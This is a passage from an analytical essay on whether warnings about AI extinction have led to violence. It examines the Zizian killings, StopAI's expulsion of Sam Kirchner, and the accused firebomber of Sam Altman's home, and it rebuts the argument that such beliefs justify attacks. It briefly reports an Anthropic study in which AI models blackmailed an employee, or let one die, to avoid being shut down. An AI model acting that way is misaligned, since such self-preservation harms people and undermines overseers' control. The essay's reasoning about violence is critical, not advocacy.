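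Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, gives a more detailed account of how a fringe forms. The community is a loose network of people, many of them worried about AI, that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. It has produced several extreme groups, and according to Ian Leslie's summary of Brennan's explanation, these attract anxious people who hope to perfect themselves and long to be heroic, especially those without the technical skill to get a job in AI safety research. A charismatic leader then takes advantage of them. The rationalist principle of taking ideas seriously, which holds that people should live by the arguments they accept, also contributes.

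Brennan's account gives public rhetoric a smaller role than the escalation claim does. It explains such groups by who joins and who leads them, and they need not be about AI. An allegedly abusive man founded Black Lotus, one of Leslie's examples, at the Burning Man festival, and the group took its metaphysics from a role-playing game. If Brennan is right, a softer essay in *Time* would have done little to prevent such groups.

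Yudkowsky does not neatly fit the charge of escalation. He has not softened his language about the danger, as the title of his 2025 book shows, but he has become more careful in what he says about force, as his apology for the nuclear remark and his institute's draft treaty show. Evidence of escalation would have to come from people at the edge of the movement.

### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, whose first name gave the group its label, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. She avidly read Yudkowsky's fiction and the rationalist forum LessWrong. Later she turned against two of the community's institutions, the Center for Applied Rationality and Yudkowsky's MIRI. She and her associates accused them of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring the welfare of animals. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and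 several others at a protest against one of the Center's events. Her associates reject the name "Zizians" and deny that they have a leader or are even a group.

Max Read wrote in a newsletter essay that the group was implicated in at least six murders. Six people died, but two were associates of the group.

- November 2022: Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, had sued several tenants from the group for unpaid rent. By his account, a number of them attacked him with knives and a sword. He shot two, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with Borhanian's murder, on the theory that their attack had caused Lind to shoot.
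- December 2022: Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of one associate, at their home in Pennsylvania.
- 17 January 2025: Someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify. Prosecutors charged another associate and alleged that silencing Lind was the motive.
- 20 January 2025: Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont for an immigration check. Maland and one of the two people in the car, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the shootout that followed.

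The courts have decided little of this. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, reported that Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents. The district attorney didn't claim to know that she had fired the gun, but said she was "certainly aligned with those who did". In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty over Maland's death and could face execution if convicted. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that a September hearing was the first in Youngblut's case for more than a year. The trial over the 2022 attack on Lind is due to begin in January 2027. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported that LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case there.

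Half of the escalation claim fits these events very well. A small group split off from a community preoccupied with the end of the world, its members cut themselves off from old friends, and people died. The other half hardly fits. The dead were a landlord, a couple in or near their seventies, a border agent and two members of the group, none of whom built AI. Where prosecutors have alleged a motive, it concerns a witness or a dispute over rent.

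The dates also weaken any connection between these deaths and the *Time* essay, because three of the six came before it. LaSota broke with the community even earlier, when few people outside the field had heard of AI risk.

The group did, however, count AI among the threats to sentient life, along with the meat industry, and LaSota wrote about who was best suited to do AI safety research. Its members also drew on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky devised. Under this theory, roughly, an agent should choose as if it were deciding how all accurate copies and predictions of it will behave. Some people have concluded from it that nobody has a reason to blackmail an agent known never to give in. The Zizians turned this into a demand for resolute opposition to anything they considered a serious wrong, which was dangerous because they were in a dispute with their landlord.

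Yudkowsky's ideas are therefore connected to the group, but through a theory of rational choice rather than his warnings about extinction. Most readers of that theory never joined the group. The man charged with killing Lind dictated a statement to reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he described himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

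### Sam Kirchner and StopAI

The Kirchner case is much better evidence for Balik's charge, although nobody died in it. Sam Kirchner co-founded StopAI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence because it expects the technology to cause human extinction. The group required its members to remain nonviolent, and they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

In November 2025, according to StopAI, Kirchner assaulted another member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. RealClearMarkets, drawing on reporting in *The Atlantic*, described the alleged assault and quoted Kirchner as saying that the "nonviolence ship has sailed". StopAI said the member he allegedly hit feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. The group expelled him and told the police. On 21 November its members found his home unlocked and empty, and warned the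 companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices that day.

StopAI also said it knew of no specific threat. The alleged assault was over money, and the lockdown was a response to what people feared Kirchner might do. The remark about nonviolence is what matters for the escalation claim. If he said it and meant it, someone who had organized his life around preventing extinction had given up on peaceful means after trying them for more than a year. No other case before April 2026 comes as close to the pattern.

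StopAI's reaction can support either side. The group broke with a founder over what he said about violence, before any attack on an AI company, and reported him to the police and to the companies it was campaigning against. A movement whose members simply compete to sound more extreme wouldn't have done that. But expulsion also isolates an angry man from the people who might have calmed him down, which is how a fringe forms according to the escalation claim. It's hard to see what else StopAI should have done, since keeping him would have been worse.

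The fire at Altman's house doesn't fit this pattern. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups condemned the violence and said that Moreno-Gama had never belonged to either. If prosecutors are right about him, he was a newcomer who had posted on PauseAI's forum, not a veteran who had split from the movement. The escalation claim would then need a different mechanism, in which the rhetoric reaches strangers directly, without competition among members.

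### The shots in Indianapolis

Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* discussed the fire alongside the shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman in the same month. The shooting more likely came out of a local fight over development than out of fear of superintelligence. The councilman had supported one local data center project, and Americans who fight such projects usually talk about electricity bills, water, noise and land. The "No data centers" note gave no reason, and its writer could in principle have feared superintelligence, since Yudkowsky also wants large computing clusters shut down. But somebody trying to prevent extinction would have little to gain from frightening a city councilman.

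*Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI is creating conditions that have led to political violence before: people think a technology is doing concentrated harm, they think the institutions that should help them are closed, and they can see individuals who seem responsible. This framework covers both the shooting and the fire, because a councilman who voted for a data center fits that description as well as a famous chief executive does. Extinction is one of several grievances in this account, and a man who has lost his job to software might have a stronger one.

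The framework is easy to apply after the fact but hard to test, because millions of people meet all three conditions and do nothing. If it is right that people are more dangerous when they think every peaceful channel is closed, a lawful campaign might prevent some violence by giving frightened people something to do. The escalation claim leaves out this possibility. But the same campaign can also add to their fear, and it is an open question which effect is larger.

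### Campaigners for regulation and enemies of technology

*Beyond Misuse* builds on the work of Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, who has warned against conflating groups that want AI regulated with extremists who use violence against technology. The extremists hope to bring down industrial society, usually along with the state that protects it, whereas PauseAI wants governments to pass laws and sign treaties, which would fail without strong states to enforce them.

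Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* comes close to the confusion Lubrano describes. It compares the April attack with the campaign of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology would end in disaster for humanity. The comparison has some merit, since Kaczynski also believed he was preventing a catastrophe. But his first bomb went off in 1978, the year before Yudkowsky was born, which shows that violence against technologists doesn't need an AI safety movement to inspire it.

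Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, drew an even cruder distinction. As Gizmodo described it, he divides people into those who expect AI to bring limitless abundance and the doomers, who take a very negative view. This leaves out people who want AI to succeed and also want it regulated, which would include most AI safety advocates, including many who work for AI companies.

Lubrano's distinction is a better defense of organizations than of ideas. PauseAI's peaceful aims are a good reason not to call it extremist, but someone could still hear its warnings and decide that a treaty would take too long.

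### How few the cases are

Excluding the incidents with another apparent motive leaves one alleged attack and one scare. Moreno-Gama has not yet been tried, and Kirchner isn't known to have attacked any company. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, and many more have read the arguments behind it. The warnings very rarely lead to violence, and Tech Policy Press itself wrote of "a select few".

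A low rate of violence doesn't refute the escalation claim, which is only that a fringe will act, and one person with a firebomb can kill a family. The timing offers Balik some support, because both cases came within five months of each other after some two decades of warnings from Yudkowsky. But over the same period AI became much more capable and entered a billion people's lives, so more people had reason to fear it whether or not the rhetoric had changed. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations or to establish a trend. Since April, much of the news about violence near the movement has come from court proceedings in the Zizian cases, which concern deaths in 2022 and January 2025.

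Americans have also attacked public figures over many other issues. A gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Another killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, and a third killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. The US Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and worrying statements aimed at members of Congress and those around them in 2024, and more than 14,000 in 2025. These are threats rather than attacks, and the police may have become better at finding them, but the upward trend is clear enough.

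One of these crimes closely resembles the fire in San Francisco. In April 2025, a man used Molotov cocktails to set fire to the official residence of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, while the governor's family slept inside. He blamed Shapiro for the suffering of Palestinians and was not responding to any movement's warning that the world was about to end. He later pleaded guilty.

The general rise can explain why a young man with a grievance might think of violence at all. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Moreno-Gama had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who was charged with the UnitedHealthcare killing. That example came from a dispute about health insurance, so it can't explain why anyone would choose the head of OpenAI. A belief about AI is the obvious candidate to explain that choice.

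## Whether believing that AI will probably kill everyone justifies violence

Several critics argue that believing AI will probably kill everyone would justify an attack on Altman, not just explain it. Most of them plainly don't want more attacks. They make the argument to discredit the belief, or to discredit people who hold it but still condemn the fire.

The argument has mostly appeared in posts a sentence or two long. Written out in full, it goes like this:

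1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep developing it.
2. Preventing that outweighs almost any harm.
3. Lawful ways of preventing it are failing.
4. Violence against the people building it is therefore justified.
5. Anyone who accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth is insincere or inconsistent.

### Who has argued this

The most powerful person to suggest that violence follows from believing AI will probably kill everyone was Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI. On 12 April he wrote that doomers should take "a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Wright quotes another of his posts in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026): "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies.'"

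"Logical outcome" can mean that violence follows from what Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book, or that the book was bound to provoke someone to violence. These are very different accusations, because a book can provoke an unstable reader even if its argument doesn't support violence. The investor Garry Tan was clearer about which he meant when he called the fire "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. That is a claim about what people will do, and it leaves open whether they have reasoned well.

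Sarah Haider's view, as Shapira relayed it to Alioto, was that a person with a high P(doom) would naturally call for violence or at least condone it, and that doomers have "gotta own it". Shapira disagreed with her but thought she argued in good faith and was one of the best representatives of the position.

Dossier published the longest version of this argument. It says that most AI safety advocates openly embrace utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their results, and that under such ethics "the larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response". It concludes that the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action" and asks what believers will do if coalition building fails and democracy proves too slow. Dossier accepts that the movement's condemnations of the fire seem sincere, but says they will "ring hollow" until somebody answers that question.

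An essay on the website Campbell Ramble was titled *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. When someone shared it on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter agreed that a person who really believed Yudkowsky would be taking "direct action against a clear and present danger". Another asked whether this applied only to AI. Some people think that accidents in gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, put millions of lives at risk. Hardly anyone thinks these people should quit their jobs and become terrorists, or accuses them of faking their concern because they write to their representatives instead.

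Many people reject the argument's premise. A review in Lawfare called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, and Alioto thinks a P(doom) of 50 percent has no sound basis. But even if a belief in AI's danger might lead to violence, that doesn't show that AI is safe. Yudkowsky mocked that inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* by imagining laws of physics that prevent a fact from being true if it could be used to argue for violence. An X user called florence made the same point in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writing that many critics seem to think either that no new technology could ever threaten humanity's existence or that nobody may say so if one does.

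### The title of the book

Krishnan misquoted the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replacing "anyone" with "we". This may have been a slip, but the difference matters. If the danger came from one company, stopping that company would remove it. The title says that everyone dies no matter who builds a superintelligence, so attacking one builder would not remove the danger.

The title is also a conditional. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Soares what it meant, Soares began by repeating the condition that someone builds artificial superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks people who believe the title's claim should say it. He described it as a statement of cause and effect, without moral blame, and contrasted it with calling everyone who tries to build the technology a mass murderer.

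One of his readers objected that cause and blame are not so easy to separate, because drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they didn't intend but could have foreseen. The objection is fair, since a reader who believes the title will find it hard not to blame people who keep building AI. But courts decide how to punish drunk drivers, and nobody thinks their guilt gives a stranger the right to burn down their houses.

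Alioto objected to the tone. He told Shapira that "Everybody dies", as he remembered the title, was about the least subtle thing anyone could say, and that the authors had put it on the cover in big letters. He thought such language sold books, and that long explanations posted later on X couldn't undo its effect. The title is meant to alarm people, but it doesn't tell them what to do. The book proposes an international ban.

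### Whether violence would lower the risk

The critics' argument depends on the assumption that violence would make extinction less likely, which they rarely state. Soares challenged this assumption in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Yudkowsky made the case at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April. He argued that AI development doesn't depend on any one person. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, since Nvidia already sells all it can make.

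He thinks partial success also achieves little. Stopping one coal power station keeps some carbon out of the air, but stopping 5 percent of AI research doesn't save 5 percent of humanity, because everybody still dies, slightly later. A superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California, so a ban has to hold everywhere, and only states can impose such a ban.

Yudkowsky asked people who doubt this to imagine a headline about his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and whether anyone would conclude from it that AI had stopped forever. He also compared the critics' reasoning to asking how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before killing puppies. The parent's certainty doesn't matter, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

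His comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful. In 1945, many people thought that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. They worked on agreements to stop the weapons from spreading instead of attacking uranium mine owners to prove their sincerity, because such attacks would have left every government with the same reasons to want a bomb.

This also answers the claim that lawful means are failing. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that unlawful means would succeed. Dossier wrote that no prominent doomer had said what should happen if the political effort failed, but Yudkowsky had done so three years earlier. In replies to critics of the *Time* essay, collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal and wrote, "I expect that we all die." He opposed violence even though he thought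 the lawful route would probably fail.

By 2026 Yudkowsky had seen some progress. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that when politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centers, he told them an AI could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added limits on chip exports. Wright was less encouraged. He pointed to the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given to a political group that fights AI regulation, and argued that a sense of being shut out of politics might have moved the attacker as much as Yudkowsky's arguments did. If so, the belief that lawful means are failing comes partly from efforts to block regulation.

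A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the puppies were a poor comparison, and I suspect most readers who needed persuading would agree.

The attacker presumably thought Altman was helping to cause the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested imagining someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. That person has at least picked a target he associates with cancer, but he is wrong about how much difference the bombing would make.

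Yudkowsky's argument against violence has a bigger gap. He wants a treaty, and treaties take time to negotiate, so delaying AI would be worth something to him. He therefore needs to show not only that violence wouldn't stop AI, but also that it would reduce the chance of a treaty by enough to outweigh the value of any delay.

### What the stakes can and can't do

An example with invented numbers shows why so much depends on this. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and would do either a million or a billion units of damage. Some harmful act does 10 units of damage whatever else happens.

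| Effect of the act on the risk | Overall result if the catastrophe costs 1 million | Overall result if it costs 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 10 worse | 10 worse |
| Rises to 51% | 10,010 worse | 10,000,010 worse |
| Falls to 49% | 9,990 better | 9,999,990 better |

If a violent act doesn't change the risk, it only does harm, however bad the catastrophe would be. If it raises the risk, higher stakes make it a worse idea. Dossier's formula, in which a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, leaves out the effect of the response, which is what utilitarians care about most.

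As the bottom row shows, Dossier is right that large enough stakes will outweigh almost any harm for somebody who counts only results and is sure that an act would lower the risk. With a billion units at stake, the act would break even if it cut the risk by one part in 100 million.

But nobody can predict that precisely how a crime will affect world politics, and a person who is angry and frightened is likely to judge badly. In *Are you saying we should panic?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that any "naive utilitarian" who thinks violence would help should stop reasoning about consequences and follow deontological rules, which are duties that hold whatever results a person expects.

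### Whether violence would backfire

Advocates have argued that violence would raise the risk. Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like "cowards caving to terrorists", according to The AI Daily Brief. The AI researcher David Krueger expected terrorism to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent.

The forum post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists 18 reasons against violence, some of them specific to AI. It argues that China's government doesn't tolerate private violence and would probably stop talking to any movement associated with it, which could end the prospect of a treaty between China and the United States. Frightened laboratories would keep outsiders away and treat employees who raised concerns as security threats, and executives who feared for their lives might develop AI faster. The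 post also responds to people who think the situation is already hopeless by pointing out that a rise in the risk from 98 to 99 percent would still be a catastrophic loss, because it would halve humanity's chance of survival.

A commenter found the list unconvincing, writing that small groups sometimes do well against powerful states and that a violent faction might stay separate enough not to damage the mainstream's reputation, as radical environmentalists have. The fire at Altman's house is evidence against the second point, because within two days a White House adviser was blaming doomers in general, even though the accused man held no position in any campaign group.

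The broader evidence is less clear than Yudkowsky suggested. He wrote that statistics show nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police. Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* brought up the American Revolution and former members of the Weather Underground who later got comfortable university jobs. The revolution is a poor parallel for a modern state with elections and police. The university jobs show that some of the bombers did well, but not that their cause succeeded.

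Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier, was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire. A critic replied that researchers may be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence works. So the evidence that violence fails is stronger than the evidence that it backfires, and Yudkowsky's argument relies partly on each. The case that violence backfires is stronger for AI than those figures suggest, because his plan depends on governments agreeing to something they could easily refuse.

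Alioto agreed with Yudkowsky here, though he disagreed with him about much else. He told Shapira that Ted Kaczynski's bombs had "invalidated entirely" anything Kaczynski might have had to say. When Shapira asked whether that would apply to a theorem, Alioto made an exception for mathematics.

### Condemned either way

The critics end their argument by accusing believers of bad faith. Mowshowitz collected blunt examples from after the fire. One person called believers who were unwilling to be violent "cowards". Another told them to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet. A third asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she didn't bomb a data center if stopping AI was so important.

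Mowshowitz called this a trap. Critics would treat an advocate who supports violence as a dangerous extremist to be stopped, and would say that one who condemns it can't really believe in the danger, so everyone can ignore the warning. Since they count either answer against the advocate, they aren't using the answer as evidence of anything. Mowshowitz thought the critics couldn't imagine someone who wanted to do only moral things, or only effective things, even as the stakes rose.

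Dean Ball's suspicion was milder. The AI Daily Brief reported that he compared the leaders' condemnations to "this is not financial advice", which people say to protect themselves while giving financial advice. Some of the condemnations may be self-protective in that way, but a listener can't tell from the wording alone, and Yudkowsky had already argued against violence in 2023, when he wasn't under pressure to respond to an attack.

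In his essay, Yudkowsky directly addressed young people whom the taunts might reach. People who taunt you into a fight expect to gain from it, he wrote, so the taunt is a sign that violence would help their side. This is good advice, although many of the taunters were probably less calculating than he suggests. He added that they were "bad apples and not a bad barrel", since others who favored faster AI development had objected to the posts.

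### Alioto's two answers

Near the end of their debate, Shapira asked Alioto whether a high P(doom) implied calling for violence, or at least condoning it, as Haider had argued. Alioto called this "an absolutely valid argument". He questioned how Shapira had arrived at a P(doom) of 50 percent but did not dispute what followed from it.

Shapira then realized that they might be talking about different things. They had spent an hour on airstrikes, but Haider's side meant that doomers should condone acts like the attack at Altman's house. Alioto reversed himself at once, saying "Absolutely not" and then "I categorically reject it."

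The two answers are consistent if Alioto was using "violence" in his own broad sense the first time. He could think that a person who expects extinction would reasonably want a treaty with military enforcement but has no reason to approve of a firebomb. That view would be close to Yudkowsky's.

But Alioto never quite explained why Shapira's beliefs don't justify the firebombing. He said that Shapira wasn't responsible for what others with the same beliefs did. Shapira replied that he was really asking whether it would be rational for him to condone the attack. Alioto again said no, and pointed out that Shapira had clearly and publicly refused to condone it. That refusal is a reason to think well of Shapira, but it doesn't show that refusing fits his beliefs. To show that, Alioto would have needed an argument like Yudkowsky's.

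### Strategic or moral

One objection applies even if violence would certainly backfire. An X user called XLR8Harder wrote that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting violence, and The AI Daily Brief considered this the harder point to answer. Advocates who hold back only because they think an attack wouldn't work might act differently if they thought one would.

This describes the main argument of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* fairly well. Yudkowsky chose not to dwell on the reply that people like him "may be good people with morals". He wrote that some readers wouldn't believe it, whereas the fact that violence wouldn't work is an answer for everyone. That makes sense for readers who distrust him, but it doesn't restrain a reader who thinks violence would work.

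At least one commenter on the essay seemed to be such a reader. The commenter who had cited the English Civil War also wrote that we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will "abstain from acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone". The comment was about people with no other recourse, which hardly describes a movement whose best-known writer had met with Senator Bernie Sanders the month before, as someone pointed out in the Hacker News discussion.

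In 2023, Yudkowsky had given a different kind of reason against violence, one that doesn't depend on whether it would work. In the replies collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he used the example of a city councilor who enforces zoning rules that Yudkowsky considers wrong. He opposed shooting the councilor because the difference between lawful and unlawful force matters, and ignoring it harms society. But he also wrote that breaking the law isn't always wrong and following it isn't always right, and that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against slavery.

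*Are you saying we should panic?*, a supplement to his book, takes a position somewhere in between. It mentions no attack on Altman and was probably written before the fire. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they aren't strict pacifists, that some things are worth risking lives for, and that violent outbursts would make things worse. They recommend moral rules, but mainly to people whose calculations have gone wrong. A critic could call that strategy too, but it's a more dependable strategy than working out the odds each time, because people who follow it would distrust any calculation that led them to violence.

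The objection may fit one essay, but it doesn't fit the movement, because other advocates condemned violence without relying on strategy. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Covarrubias said that violence is wrong whatever cause a person believes they are serving.

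Mowshowitz condemned violence on both moral and practical grounds and wrote that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". He also defended people who mention only the practical reason. He argued that nearly everyone agrees firebombing a house is immoral, so advocates spend their time on the practical reason, which isn't obvious. He compared demanding that they also say violence would be wrong even if it worked to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and getting angry at having had to ask. He's right that failing to address a hypothetical doesn't prove bad intentions.

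The two kinds of reason also overlap. One of the posts Mowshowitz quoted said it was incoherent to believe that a man will cause human extinction but that nobody may use force to stop him. This draws on the ordinary belief that people may use force to protect others from a killer. But ordinary morality also requires the force to be necessary and to have a real chance of stopping the killing. If Yudkowsky is right that AI development would continue without Altman, hurting him would protect nobody, which would make it wrong as well as useless.

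If someone is convinced that an attack would work, Yudkowsky's argument can dissuade him only by changing his mind about the facts. Mowshowitz's rule allows no force except what the state needs to enforce the law, so it forbids the attack even if he remains convinced.

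## What is known about what influenced the accused man

The case for violence is weak, but it could still have persuaded Daniel Moreno-Gama. The public knows a good deal about him for a man still awaiting trial. He wrote essays, posted on the forums of two campaign groups, and gave a long interview about ten weeks before the fire at Altman's house. But much of this information is his own account. Most of the rest comes from prosecutors, his lawyers, the two groups, and the groups' critics, who all have a stake in how his motives are explained.

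### From YouTube to PauseAI

The accused man, then 19, described what influenced him in a remote interview in late January with Andy Mills, host of the podcast The Last Invention. Mills released an edited version on 16 April as *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). The title assumes the man's guilt, which no court has established.

Moreno-Gama said he had grown up online, arguing with strangers in YouTube comments. He watched clips of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later supported Bernie Sanders. He was in his second year of high school when ChatGPT came out, and at first he thought it was wonderful because it could do his homework. Then he got curious about what it was and started watching videos about the dangers of AI. He couldn't remember which he saw first, but guessed it was one of Yudkowsky's. He also named the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety advocate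 Connor Leahy.

By his account, he changed his mind slowly. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong and waited for somebody to refute him, but thought Yudkowsky's critics never addressed his main arguments. He started telling his parents and everyone else he knew about the arguments, and admitted he became annoying about it. His mother suggested he join an organization, so in 2024 he joined PauseAI. RealClearMarkets, relying on *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that he called himself a "crusader" after reading Yudkowsky and other critics of AI.

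He said all this before his arrest, so he wasn't building a legal defense. But he knew he was talking to a journalist, who told him during the interview that the story was about political violence.

### The dispute over the Discord server

PauseAI's Discord server is a chat forum that anyone can join. According to PauseAI, the accused man posted 34 messages there in about two years and never took part in a campaign or attended an event. Holly Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US organizes in separate channels and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding".

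On 3 December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI says its moderators flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him, presumably about this one, though it doesn't say which. On a campaign group's server, "act" might mean writing to a senator, and the message looks much more sinister after the April attacks than it could have looked to a moderator in December.

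He stayed on the server after the warning. PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had posted in the weeks before the attack (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*).

Garry Tan calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member who held "six community roles" on the Discord server, which seems to contradict the group's statement that he had no role. Both could be true, because a role on Discord is a label on a user's account. Some roles give moderators their powers, but others show only a member's country or interests, and many servers let people choose these for themselves. Tan doesn't say what the six roles were, so they are not evidence that PauseAI trusted Moreno-Gama with anything.

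Tan also says that PauseAI deleted the accused man's messages after the attack. PauseAI says that a moderator began removing them, as moderators do whenever they ban someone, and that others stopped this when they realized investigators might want the messages. Neither Tan nor PauseAI says how many were deleted. More seriously, Tan alleges that another user had earlier complained about violent rhetoric on the server and that moderators deleted the complaint. He gives no source and doesn't say whose rhetoric the complaint was about. PauseAI's statement doesn't address this allegation.

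He also joined StopAI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. StopAI says that he got a firm yes and never posted there again. His question caught the attention of Mills's team. Mills wrote in Longview Investigations, the newsletter of the company that makes the podcast, that a reporter privately messaged the man to ask him to elaborate, and that he replied with his remark about "Luigi-ing" tech executives.

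RealClearMarkets says the accused man made that remark "in online chats", which makes it sound as if a whole community heard it. According to Mills, the man made it privately to a journalist, so no moderator at either group could have acted on it.

### His essays

According to The Decoder, Moreno-Gama published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack between January and March 2026. In one of them, *AI Existential Risk* (Moreno-Gama, 2026), he set out his case about AI and called human extinction "nearly certain".

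His two reasons were that AI is improving ever faster and will soon do its own research, and that nobody knows how to make its goals match people's. He based the second mainly on an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tested models in invented workplace scenarios. By his account, when an employee planned to shut the main models down, they blackmailed the employee 79 to 96 percent of the time, and in a harsher version several usually let the employee die. He concluded that current models would kill to preserve themselves, which goes further than the experiment supports because researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke such behavior.

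The accused man's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is close to 100 percent. That is much nearer to Yudkowsky's view than to the estimates he quotes from Elon Musk (10 to 20 percent) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (25 percent), so the executives' figures can't explain it. His essay quotes or cites Amodei, Musk and Altman on the dangers of AI, and mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's book only once, as further reading. Counting citations could therefore overstate how much AI companies influenced him compared with Yudkowsky.

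Moreno-Gama's demands were political. He wanted governments to stop building data centers, halt AI research, shrink the existing centers under supervision, and make treaties with China and other countries, similar to those on nuclear weapons. He asked readers to share information, campaign and protest. Tan presents the essay's line about dealing with "the threat first" and asking questions later as a warning of what was coming. But in context, Moreno-Gama was saying that it didn't matter why AI developers ignored the danger.

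In other passages, Moreno-Gama called the heads of AI companies probable sociopaths and made unproven criminal accusations against Altman. None of this follows from the belief that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky argues that AI development would continue without Altman, so his argument gives no reason to single Altman out. Moreno-Gama's personal contempt for Altman did give him a reason, and that contempt doesn't seem to have come from Yudkowsky's argument.

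Another post, "A Eulogy for Man", comes closer to violence. In the extracts The Decoder printed, he admired two archetypes, the Martyr and the Warrior, and the Warrior will kill for his ideas as well as die for them. He asked readers to follow their spirit and said goodbye, hoping to meet them in another life. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* also describes a tone that hardened over time.

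Some of what he wrote came from outside the debate about AI. The podcast episode *The First Anti-AI Firebombing* describes his Substack as promoting "IQ nationalism", which no AI safety group campaigns for. Tan quotes a memoir that the accused man wrote for a college English class, in which he called himself a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. If the quotation is accurate, it somewhat supports Dossier's theory that this kind of ethics is what makes the belief in extinction dangerous, though many students write similar things.

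### What he said about violence in January

Mills asked Moreno-Gama how far people should go to stop AI. He said they needed to exhaust peaceful means, such as protest and sharing information, before they even thought about violence. Mills then asked whether people would have to stop extinction by any means necessary if the industry stayed on its current path. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama said, "I'll say no comment."

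He said the "Luigi-ing" remark was a provocation that nobody should take too literally. When Mills asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference and it wasn't practical.

This was roughly the argument Yudkowsky would make at length in April. It was also the purely strategic restraint that worried XLR8Harder. If the charges are true, within three months Moreno-Gama either stopped believing that violence was useless or stopped caring whether it was. Or he may have been hiding his real views from a reporter. Mills wrote in April that Moreno-Gama believed the time for violence had come, but in the published interview Moreno-Gama doesn't go that far.

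Mills later recalled one of Moreno-Gama's answers that struck him differently after the arrest. When asked about Luigi Mangione, Moreno-Gama had said he didn't agree with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it".

### "Your Last Warning"

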